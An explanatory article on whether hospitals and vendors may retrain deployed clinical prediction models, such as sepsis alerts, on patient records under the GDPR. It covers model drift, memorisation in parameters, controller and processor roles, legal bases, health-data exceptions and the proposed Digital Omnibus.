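# Retraining deployed AI models on personal data: GDPR limits, memorisation and the options for healthcare

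## Why deployed models need updating, and the two privacy questions this raises

Retraining a deployed AI model means updating it with new data after it has entered use. Organisations do this because patients, equipment and working habits change while the model does not. In medicine, the most useful new data are the records of the patients the model already serves. In the European Union, those records fall under the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies its strictest rules to health data and a few other sensitive categories. A hospital may therefore need to reuse some of the most tightly restricted data to keep its model accurate.

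### How a model learns

A predictive model is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. During training, a program feeds past records through the model, compares each prediction with what happened to the patient, and computes the loss, a single number that grows as predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, the loss is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. For a patient who developed sepsis, the loss is about 2.3 if the model had put the risk at 10%, and about 0.2 if it had put the risk at 80%.

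The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The program then takes a small step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

It repeats this over many batches of records. Each step depends on the records in its batch, so the records shape the final numbers. A network can therefore retain details of single records as well as the general pattern, which is called memorisation.

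### How clinical models drift

Drift is a change in the data, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a deployed model less accurate. Two measures, discrimination and calibration, show it. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a patient who goes on to have the event got a higher score than one who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them has the event.

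A model's calibration can worsen even while it still ranks patients well by risk. A classic example is EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so the formula still ranked patients well when, by the end, it overstated their average risk by a factor of 2.7.

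*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ideal calibration slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. The sepsis system's figures changed as follows:

| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
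|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| First six months of use | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, and a negative intercept usually means that they are too high on average. Monitoring the AUROC alone would have revealed almost nothing in the first six months. The decline was much more closely associated with missing inputs and changes in data availability than with changes in patient demographics. These associations come from four systems at one organisation, so the direction of the finding should generalise to other hospitals better than its size.

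Drift does not always cause harm. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, most of whom were employees of the software vendor Dedalus, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years. The AUROC did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis that weighed true alerts against false ones found no loss of benefit at the relevant thresholds. The paper also describes a hospital that had to switch off its sepsis predictions when alerts more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review of AI in pathology laboratories, calls retraining an option to consider case by case after a root-cause investigation.

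### From a new threshold to continual learning

There are five common ways to update a model, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they change.

| Update | What changes |
|---|---|
| Threshold change | Only the score at which staff receive an alert |
| Recalibration | A few fitted numbers that correct the model's output probabilities; the parameters stay as they were |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, starting from their current values, through further training on a smaller, newer data set |
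| Full retraining | All parameters, through a fresh training run, usually on old and new data together |
| Continual learning | The parameters, again and again, on a schedule or whenever a monitor detects drift |

Whether a hospital needs to recalibrate or refit its model depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 analysis of an intensive-care registry in Silesia, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the predictions are too high or too low overall but the relative weight of each risk factor still holds, so recalibrating the model by re-estimating its baseline risk corrects them. In structural drift, the weights themselves have changed and the model needs refitting. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death changed significantly between 2010 and 2020, but the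 fitted model showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out. A hospital that sees such associations change may therefore need only recalibration.

Fine-tuning on local records already happens in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that did poorly in several outside evaluations. Its 2022 successor, a model built from decision trees, lets each site update the parameters on its own past admissions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so sites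 still needed to set their own thresholds after fine-tuning. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. No site ran the new model without fine-tuning, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local records and how much from a better design.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of updating. The researchers built a model of hospital mortality from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and simulated its use over time. Fine-tuning the model for the type of hospital, academic or community, improved results at six of the seven, but adding more community-hospital data steadily worsened the model for academic hospitals. Continual learning worked best when the model was updated every 120 days on the latest 60 days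 of data. Longer training caused overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a model had learned earlier. During the pandemic the updated model beat the locked one by a reported 0.44 in AUROC. That would put the locked model at 0.56 or below, hardly better than chance, although the base model scored 0.75 to 0.87 across most diagnostic groups, so the finding that updating helped is more reliable than the reported size of the gain.

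### A hospital, a vendor and 20,000 records

A hypothetical hospital in the EU runs a vendor's sepsis-warning model. Its laboratory installs a new analyser that, for the same sample, gives somewhat higher readings than the old one for lactate, a blood marker that rises in sepsis. The model now receives values that used to indicate a sicker patient, so its average predicted risk climbs from 5% to 9% while the true rate stays at 5%. Nurses begin to dismiss the alerts.

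New laboratory equipment or tests can make a model less reliable, but may not always do so. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) warns that a model trained on one analytical platform may perform poorly on another. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) cites nine real examples in which new measurement procedures disrupted models' calibration. In Toronto, however, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. They did find shifts at another hospital after doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

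The hospital could try converting the new lactate values to the old scale, or recalibrating. To check a model on new data, Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which at a 5% sepsis rate means 2,000 to 4,000 admissions. The vendor asks for much more. It proposes fine-tuning on 20,000 of the hospital's admission records, including the free-text notes of doctors and nurses, because it expects the notes to contain early signs that the laboratory values miss. The records would travel as follows:

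1. Hospital staff extract the records and mark which patients developed sepsis.
2. They remove names, addresses and patient numbers and give each patient a code. The hospital keeps the list that links codes to people.
3. The hospital sends the coded file to the vendor's servers, which a cloud company may own.
4. The vendor's engineers clean the file, set part of it aside for testing and run the training. Working copies, backups and intermediate versions of the model pile up along the way.
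5. The vendor returns a new parameter file to the hospital. It then deletes the records or keeps them, and it may build the new parameters into the product that it sells to other hospitals.

Responsibility for each step depends on two roles defined in Article 4 of the GDPR. A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The full wording is in *CHAPTER I*, a copy of the GDPR's opening articles from CNPD, the Luxembourg data protection authority. *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) covers both roles and comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data protection authorities issue common guidance.

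The hospital is the controller of its patient records. The vendor is a processor while it runs the model on the hospital's instructions, and it can remain one when it fine-tunes a copy for that hospital alone. If the vendor also uses the records to improve the product it sells elsewhere, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use, possibly jointly with the hospital, even if the contract calls it a processor.

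### What kind of data the records are

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Identification can be indirect, so a record without a name may still be personal data. "Processing" covers almost any use or handling of such data, including collection, storage, alteration, disclosure and erasure. Steps 1 to 4 above, including the removal of names, are all processing.

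Article 9 generally prohibits processing special-category data, which are sensitive kinds of personal data, but allows limited exceptions. These data include health data, which Article 4 defines broadly to include information about the provision of care that reveals something about a person's health. All 20,000 records are special-category data.

Pseudonymised data are personal data that can be attributed to a particular person only with additional information, which must be kept separately and protected. The coded laboratory values fit this description, and they remain personal data for the hospital because it holds the key. The notes are harder to pseudonymise. A nurse may have written down a daughter's name, or that the patient is the village priest who fell from the church roof, and deleting the name field would not remove these details.

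The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which no one could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. This threshold is high, but researchers often treat clinical records as meeting it. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues described their German data, which included admission letters and nursing notes, as anonymised and therefore considered ethics review unnecessary.

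### Two questions that need separate answers

The vendor's proposal raises two privacy questions. The first is whether the hospital and the vendor may use these records for training. That depends on the purpose, the legal basis and, for health data, an exception to the Article 9 prohibition. The second is whether the trained model's parameters still contain personal data about the patients. That depends on what someone could extract from the model.

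In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB about these matters separately, and the Board answered them separately in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a finished model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The Board left national authorities to judge this case by case.

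The answer to one question does not settle the other. Suppose the vendor trains on the records unlawfully but then makes the model truly anonymous. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. An authority could still take action over the training itself. If instead the hospital has a sound legal ground for the training but the network memorises passages from the notes, the parameter file holds health data about the hospital's patients. A vendor that installs the file at a second hospital then needs a legal ground for passing those data on.

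For the same reason, a technique that settles the second question can leave the first open. Differential privacy, for example, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of training. With a strict enough limit, the vendor could argue that the new parameters reveal next to nothing about any single patient. But its engineers would still have received 20,000 health records and trained the model on them, and both acts need a lawful ground whatever the parameters reveal.

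## When the GDPR lets deployment data be reused for training

The GDPR allows retraining on deployment data (the records that a model processes or that build up around it while it is in use) only if an organisation meets all of its conditions. The hospital and its vendor must work out whether training is a new purpose, find a legal basis in Article 6, limit how much data they use and for how long, tell the patients, let them object, and assess the risks in advance. Health records also need an exception to the Article 9 prohibition.

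### Is retraining a new purpose?

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the purpose limitation rule, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The hospital recorded lactate values and nursing notes to treat patients, not to adjust a vendor's model, but that alone does not rule out training. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe the rule as permitting a change of purpose under narrow conditions.

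The most useful precedent concerns a software test. In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, and forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority found that Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months for no purpose, and fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. Digi challenged the decision in court, and the Budapest court referred two questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

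The CJEU answered this in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). The Court reasoned that anything an organisation does with data after collecting them is "further processing", including copying them into a new database, and that compatibility becomes an issue only if the new purpose differs from the original one. If it does, and neither the person's consent nor a law covers the new use, the organisation must weigh the factors listed in Article 6(4). The table applies these factors to Digi and to the sepsis model.

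| Article 6(4) factor | Digi's test database | Fine-tuning the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for | Unreliable alerts can harm the care for which the hospital collected the records |
| Context and relationship | Customers would expect their provider to fix faults | Patients may expect a hospital to keep its tools accurate, but fewer would expect a vendor to train on their notes |
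| Nature of the data | No sign of sensitive data | Health data throughout |
| Consequences for people | No sign of harm from the tests as such | The model may retain details from the notes |
| Safeguards | No sign that any were missing | Codes replace names, but free text can still identify a patient |

The Court looked for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and it found one between correcting errors and performing the subscription contracts. It left the final assessment to the Budapest court.

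A hospital can argue from *Digi* that repairing a tool used in care is close to care itself. The analogy is weakened because the judges relied partly on the apparent absence of sensitive data, and because a test database can be deleted, whereas training alters parameters that stay in use. Bird & Bird's note on the case, *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, suggests that meeting even one of the criteria may be enough. That is a generous reading, since the Court told the national judges to take the criteria into account in the light of all the circumstances. A hospital that relied only on the link between repair and care would leave the sensitivity of its data unaddressed.

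Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research is not considered incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include minimising the data and, where the research allows, using data that no longer identify anyone. Under the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, research includes technological development and privately funded work. A study with a protocol that compares a fine-tuned sepsis model against a recalibrated one could well qualify. A quarterly update that a vendor ships to customers looks much more like product maintenance, and calling it research in the contract would not change that. Even for research, this rule settles only compatibility, and the GDPR's other conditions still apply.

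### Which Article 6 basis fits?

Compatibility and legal basis are separate requirements, though the GDPR does not distinguish them clearly. Under Recital 50, compatible further processing needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. In *Digi*, however, the CJEU held that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. It is therefore safer to identify a legal basis for the training itself. A vendor that trains for its own purposes has little choice but to do so, because it did not collect the records and has no earlier basis to rely on.

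Article 6(1) lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and the EDPB notes that none ranks above the others. Every basis except consent requires the processing to be necessary for the purpose that basis specifies.

- **Consent.** It must be specific and freely given, and patients can withdraw it at any time. A hospital cannot easily reach 20,000 past patients, and those who reply may differ from those who do not, which can bias the model.
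- **Contract.** A hospital needs lactate values to treat a patient under a treatment contract. It rarely needs to train a model on them to do so, least of all after the patient has gone home.
- **Legal obligation.** A law must actually require the processing. A duty to check how well a tool performs is not automatically a duty to train it.
- **Vital interests.** This basis suits emergencies, such as treating an unconscious patient, and fits planned training poorly.
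- **Public task.** A public hospital can use it if EU or national law gives it a task that covers the training. How far that reaches differs from country to country.
- **Legitimate interest.** This is the usual candidate for private hospitals and vendors. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks.

The legal basis can therefore depend on who owns the hospital. A private clinic and a public university hospital might have different legal bases for the same training job on the same kind of records, and the public hospital would have to look for its basis in national law.

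### The three-step test for legitimate interest

EDPB Opinion 28/2024 sets out the steps an authority should follow to check a claim of legitimate interest involving AI models. The organisation must pass every step and document its reasoning.

**Is there a legitimate interest?** The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples include detecting fraud and improving threat detection in an information system. Keeping sepsis alerts accurate after a change of analyser would easily satisfy this step. "Improving our AI products" might fail because it is too vague.

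**Is the processing necessary?** The processing must serve the purpose, and no less intrusive route may be reasonably available. If a model that involves no personal data could do the job, using personal data is not necessary. The Board also considers the amount of data. For the hospital, this means trying simpler repairs first, such as converting the new lactate readings to the old scale or recalibrating the model. The vendor wants five to ten times as many admissions as the rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite for checking a model. Fine-tuning may well need more records than checking, but the vendor has to show why and justify using the free-text notes separately.

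The Board asks whether a less intrusive alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In the same passage, it cites an opinion by Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the CJEU, in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. In his view, the alternative need only perform adequately, even if the more intrusive system works better. The difference would matter if recalibration made the sepsis alerts reliable again but fine-tuning on the notes would also catch a few more cases early. Under the Board's wording, the hospital could argue that recalibration falls short, but under the Advocate General's view, recalibration might be good enough, and the hospital could then not use the notes. Measuring both options on a small sample would at least give the hospital evidence for whichever standard an authority applies.

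**Do the patients' interests override the organisation's legitimate interest?** This is the balancing test. The Board's factors include the nature and volume of the data, the people's relationship with the organisation, the severity and likelihood of harm, and any benefits to them, such as access to better healthcare. People's reasonable expectations play a key role. The Board does not treat formal compliance with the information duties as sufficient, so a line in the privacy policy does not prove that patients expect their notes to train a model. If a model adapts to the data people give it, an authority may also ask whether this affects only the service those people receive or changes the product for every customer.

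If the balancing test goes against the organisation, it can add safeguards. These must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so data minimisation does not count. The Board suggests replacing names in the training set with fake ones, leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and using them so that people can exercise their rights, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. The Board does not specify how long that period should be, but a hospital could, for example, announce the training, wait three months and remove the records of everyone who opts out before any data leave the hospital.

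#### Product improvement in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

Vendors commonly describe their interest as product improvement. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a German competition case about Facebook's processing of its users' data, the CJEU (2023) held that product improvement cannot in principle be ruled out as a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override the users' rights in that case, because the processing was extensive, had a significant impact on users, and was not something they could reasonably expect. It had particular doubts where the user is a child.

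A hospital vendor's interest in improving its product passes the first step of the test, so an authority cannot reject it without further analysis. But the balancing step depends on the scale of the processing, its impact on people and what they expect. A company selling a sepsis model handles data about far fewer people than a social network does, but the data are more sensitive and most patients have never heard of the company. If the records come from a children's ward, the Court's remark about children clearly applies too.

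### Retraining as both development and deployment

The Irish authority asked the EDPB about legitimate interest as a basis for processing data to "create, update and/or develop" a model. For simplicity, the EDPB divided a model's life into two phases. Development covers all stages before any deployment, including collecting and preparing the training data and training the model. Deployment covers all stages relating to the model's use and may include any operation after development.

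Retraining a released model counts as deployment because it comes after release, but it also consists of collecting data, preparing them and training, which the Board lists under development. The Board acknowledged that stages such as updating and fine-tuning may take place in either phase. It told authorities to consider whether its remarks suit the case before them, but it did not address updates separately.

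The classification matters because the Board raises different points for each phase. For development, it looks at how the organisation obtained the data and what people expected when they provided them. For deployment, it asks whether people knew that the system would learn from their input and who benefits when it does. The Board also wants authorities to distinguish the risks to people whose data trained the model from the risks to people on whom the model is used. When a hospital retrains a model, a patient admitted twice can belong to both groups, because data from her first stay can be used to train the model that scores her second.

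An organisation planning an update should therefore answer both sets of questions and decide whether each update is a separate processing activity or part of one continuing activity, since the Board allows for either. This is harder to decide with continual learning, because a hospital that followed the Toronto researchers' best schedule would start about three training runs a year, each on new patients. One assessment could cover the whole programme if it set the purpose, the types of data and the limits on the model's use in advance. A new data source or a new customer for the model would need a new assessment.

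The Board's Opinion did not analyse Article 6(4) compatibility, Article 9 or impact assessments. These are the hardest questions about retraining on patient records, so the Opinion is weak support for a vendor that cites it as approval.

### The other duties

**Minimisation.** Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. For the sepsis model, this applies to which fields the vendor receives as well as which patients' records. The vendor may need the time of each lactate measurement, but an age band could replace the full date of birth. If notes improve predictions, the hospital could send a few coded findings extracted from them, such as "new confusion", instead of the text.

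**Storage limits.** In *Digi*, the CJEU held that an organisation may not keep a test database for longer than its tests and corrections require. Digi said it had kept its database through an oversight, but the Court found the reason irrelevant. A retraining project leaves many more copies, in working files, backups and the held-out test set. Each needs a deletion date or a documented reason to keep it. Needing a fixed test set to compare later versions may be such a reason, but possible usefulness for the next model is not a specific purpose.

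Under Article 13(3), an organisation that collected data from people directly must tell them about a new purpose before it starts processing for that purpose. The hospital cannot avoid this duty by arguing that writing to 20,000 patients would take too much effort, because Article 13 has no such exemption. A vendor acting as a controller might invoke the one in Article 14, which governs data obtained from someone else, but the EDPB wants that exemption limited strictly to cases that meet all its requirements.

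Article 21 gives people the right to object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, when an organisation processes their personal data on the basis of a public task or a legitimate interest. The organisation must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Deleting a patient's record from a data set is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model, so organisations should notify patients early enough for them to object before training.

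Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and gives large-scale processing of special-category data as an example. Using twenty thousand sets of admission records, many with clinical notes, very probably counts as such processing. If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

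Regulators pay attention to these duties. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator, which leads supervision in Europe of many of the largest technology companies, handled AI products between 2021 and 2025. Outside its formal inquiries, companies can voluntarily bring it a product before launch, and its staff recommend changes. The document covers transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children, automated decisions, and documentation and its common pitfalls. Its observations come from work with multinational technology firms, so they are a better guide to the topics a hospital's regulator will raise than to how strictly that regulator will judge a local sepsis model.

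### How a vendor becomes a controller

A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it goes beyond them and determines the purposes and means of processing itself, in breach of the GDPR, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

The hospital's vendor can become a controller without anyone noticing. It receives coded records and fine-tunes a copy of the model for the hospital, as instructed. An engineer notices that the new parameters also perform better on the vendor's reference data and merges them into the main product, and the next release goes to forty other hospitals. The fine-tuning served the hospital's purpose, but the merge served the vendor's own, so if the parameters still contain personal data, the vendor is now processing those data as a controller. If the vendor goes back to the records to train the main product,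 it is a controller for that training whether or not the parameters contain personal data.

In its new role, the vendor needs its own Article 6 basis and its own Article 9 exception. It must inform patients with whom it has no relationship, handle their objections, and carry out its own impact assessment if the risk is high. Giving records to a company for that company's own purpose is also a disclosure, which the hospital must justify under purpose limitation and Article 6.

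A clause in which the hospital "instructs" the vendor to improve its services does not remove these duties, since the vendor still decides what to build and profits from the result. If the hospital and vendor decide the purposes and means together, they are joint controllers and must divide the duties in an arrangement under Article 26. The EDPB expects organisations to settle these roles before the processing starts.

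### Three versions of the hospital's plan

The hospital can organise the fine-tuning in three ways, and the records could be identical in each.

| | Hospital retrains for itself | Vendor retrains for this hospital only | Vendor retrains the product for all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's role | None in the training | Processor | Controller, possibly jointly with the hospital |
| Purpose | Accurate alerts at this hospital | Accurate alerts at this hospital | A better commercial product |
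| Likely Article 6 basis | Public task or legitimate interest | The hospital's basis | Legitimate interest for the vendor, plus a basis for the hospital's disclosure |
| Weakest point | Need for the free-text notes | Leftover copies and reuse of parameters | Compatibility and patients' expectations |

**Retraining by the hospital for its own use** has the strongest case. The link to the original purpose resembles the one in *Digi*, because the hospital is correcting a fault in a tool it uses to provide care. Patients know the hospital and can contact it to object. A patient who has gone home gains nothing from the update unless she returns, but the same was true of a Digi customer who left before the engineers fixed the fault. With good safeguards, the laboratory values should pass the compatibility test. Whether the notes pass depends on evidence that they improve the model.

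**The vendor retrains for this hospital only.** The purpose is unchanged, so the same analysis of compatibility and legal basis applies. The hospital remains responsible for everything the vendor does on its instructions. The contract should require a separate parameter file for this hospital, forbid merging it with others, name the cloud company as a sub-processor, set deletion dates for records and intermediate models, and give the hospital a way to check compliance. A promise not to reuse parameters is hard to verify from outside, which is a practical reason to run the training on the hospital's own servers even when the vendor's engineers do the work.

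**The vendor retrains the product for all customers.** Here the link to the patient's own care is weak. A patient may be glad that her records help strangers, but she probably does not expect a company to profit from them. The factors in Article 6(4), the Board's question about changing the service for all customers and the doubts in *Meta* all weigh against this reuse. The vendor can reasonably argue that more varied data may make the product safer for everyone, including patients at hospitals too small to fine-tune a model themselves. An authority could accept that interest and still find that the vendor could serve it by less intrusive means, or that the patients' interests outweigh it. A properly designed research project, real consent, or data that no longer identify anyone would put the vendor in a stronger legal position.

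Many commercial arrangements combine the last two plans, with the vendor fine-tuning for one hospital and reserving the right to "use learnings" for its products. The hospital should assess such an arrangement as training for all customers unless the contract defines "learnings" narrowly enough to exclude records, parameters and anything derived from identifiable patients.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

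In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would have stated that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Negotiations on the article between member states' governments in the Council of the EU have been unusual.

In February 2026 the Council's presidency, which chairs the talks, asked the governments for their views on the provision. By 15 April they had explicitly opposed it in their second compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The provision was still missing in early June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that much of the reform had moved into recitals and guidance from the EDPB.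 In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that governments looked set to adopt what campaigners called a blanket permission for AI training. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position (ST 14756/26), which restored the provision as Article 88bis.

Observers disagree about what Article 88bis would do. noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make AI processing automatically lawful, because the text presumes an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes data "in the context of AI". It adds that the Council's references to Article 21, on objections, and Article 24, on organisational measures, have no effect because both apply anyway. By contrast, Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus* on the German site KIberblick, says the article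 permits processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and infers that the balancing test survives because it is part of that provision. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, though he calls it shaky.

Existing law supports the view that the balancing test survives. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing for legitimate interests "except where such interests are overridden" by those of the person concerned. An article that refers organisations to that provision also applies the exception, unless it expressly says otherwise. noyb is concerned about practice as much as wording, because a company that can cite an article naming AI will start from a stronger position, and an authority may hesitate to find against it. noyb is right about the safeguards where processing rests on legitimate interest,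 since the right to object already applies there. However, Cornelißen reports that the Council would extend that right to AI processing on any legal basis. That would be new, because people cannot currently use Article 21 to object to processing that rests on a contract, for instance.

Article 88bis would affect the hospital's three plans unevenly. It would mostly help the vendor that trains for all customers, by making its Article 6 basis more secure. It would do little for a public hospital, which cannot use legitimate interest for its official tasks. A more secure legal basis would also not settle whether the reuse is compatible with the original purpose, since the CJEU held in *Digi* that the principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively. The Council's new exception for sensitive data, as Cornelißen describes it, covers traces that end up in a training set incidentally, so it would probably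 not cover a file of hospital admissions, which consists of health data by design.

A less prominent change, described by Cornelißen, could matter more. Under a new article, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. Anyone who processes data on another's behalf would remain under the GDPR, so a vendor acting as the hospital's processor would keep all its duties, while a vendor that received the same coded laboratory values for its own product might have none. The hospital would still have to justify the disclosure, and the rule would probably not cover notes that identify patients by their content. Even so, the rule could favour vendors that use the data for their own products, which is the arrangement patients are least likely to expect.

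None of this is law yet. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. EU leaders had wanted the pending omnibus packages agreed by the end of 2026. Until an amended GDPR takes effect, a hospital that plans to retrain its model has to pass the current tests.

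## The stricter rules for health data

A hospital that has found a basis for retraining under Article 6 of the GDPR also needs an exception under Article 9 to use the records. Article 9(1) prohibits processing special-category data, and Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, (a) to (j). Legitimate interest is not one of them, so even if the sepsis vendor passed all three steps of the legitimate-interest test, training on the 20,000 admissions would be unlawful without an exception.

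The CJEU confirmed in December 2023 that processing health data under the healthcare exception must also satisfy a condition in Article 6(1). The case concerned the medical service of the health insurers in North Rhine, which had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit to work. A hospital should look for an exception first, because without one it cannot process health data even if it passes the balancing test.

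Six of the ten exceptions have little to do with retraining. They concern employment and social security, emergencies in which the person cannot consent, members of non-profit bodies, data that people have published themselves, legal claims, and substantial public interests laid down in law. The other four are explicit consent, healthcare, public health and research. Public health and research both need a supporting EU or national law, and healthcare needs either such a law or a contract with a health professional. Article 9(4) also lets each member state add its own conditions for health data, so the same training job can be lawful in one member state but not in another.

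### Mixed data sets

Removing the sensitive fields from hospital records before training would leave a vendor with very little data. In October 2024 the CJEU held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. After that ruling, a table showing only patient codes and when each patient entered intensive care would almost certainly count as health data.

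The Court held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

This matters most outside healthcare. A bank that wants to retrain its customer-service chatbot on old conversations may overlook the health data in them. Some customers will have explained a missed payment by mentioning chemotherapy, and a bank that saved the conversations as one block cannot easily tell which ones did. The bank could argue that filtering out the health data before training is early enough, but this argument is uncertain because the ruling depends on whether the data could be separated at collection. Filtering would also miss some mentions of illness.

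A hospital can sometimes separate non-personal data from personal data at the source. The analyser's calibration log and weekly alert counts for each ward need not contain information about identifiable patients. These records are enough to show that something has changed, but not to retrain a model.

### Explicit consent

Article 9(2)(a) lifts the prohibition if a person explicitly consents to processing for one or more specified purposes. The person must make a clear statement, such as signing or ticking a box next to a description of the training, so a general line in the admission form is not enough.

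Consent is especially difficult to obtain for sepsis data, because many of the patients whose records matter most were too ill to be asked and some died. The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, although national rules on medical secrecy often do. A data set of patients who died and survivors who consented would overstate the death rate and probably the sepsis rate, and a model fine-tuned on it would learn the wrong base rate.

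Recital 33 of the GDPR allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research when the exact study is not yet known. This helps a hospital that asks patients for consent on admission and then runs proper studies, but it does not cover a vendor's routine product updates. If patients withdraw their consent, the earlier training remains lawful, but the next training run must leave out their data.

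Consent therefore suits prospective projects with a modest number of patients. It cannot be the basis for retraining a model that has already drifted, because the records needed come from patients who have been discharged.

### Provision of care

The exception in Article 9(2)(h) covers processing that is necessary for preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment, or the management of health systems and services. Hospitals rely on it every day, and it is the exception they would most like to use for retraining, since an accurate sepsis alert is part of good care and maintaining equipment is part of running a hospital.

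Article 9(3) also requires the data to be processed by someone under a duty of secrecy, or under the responsibility of a professional bound by professional secrecy. The duty of secrecy must come from EU or national law, or from rules set by a competent national body, so a confidentiality clause in the vendor's standard contract may not be enough. Germany has largely closed this gap. Since 2017, section 203 of its Criminal Code has let doctors share patient secrets with outside service providers where the work requires it, and has made those providers criminally liable if they disclose them.

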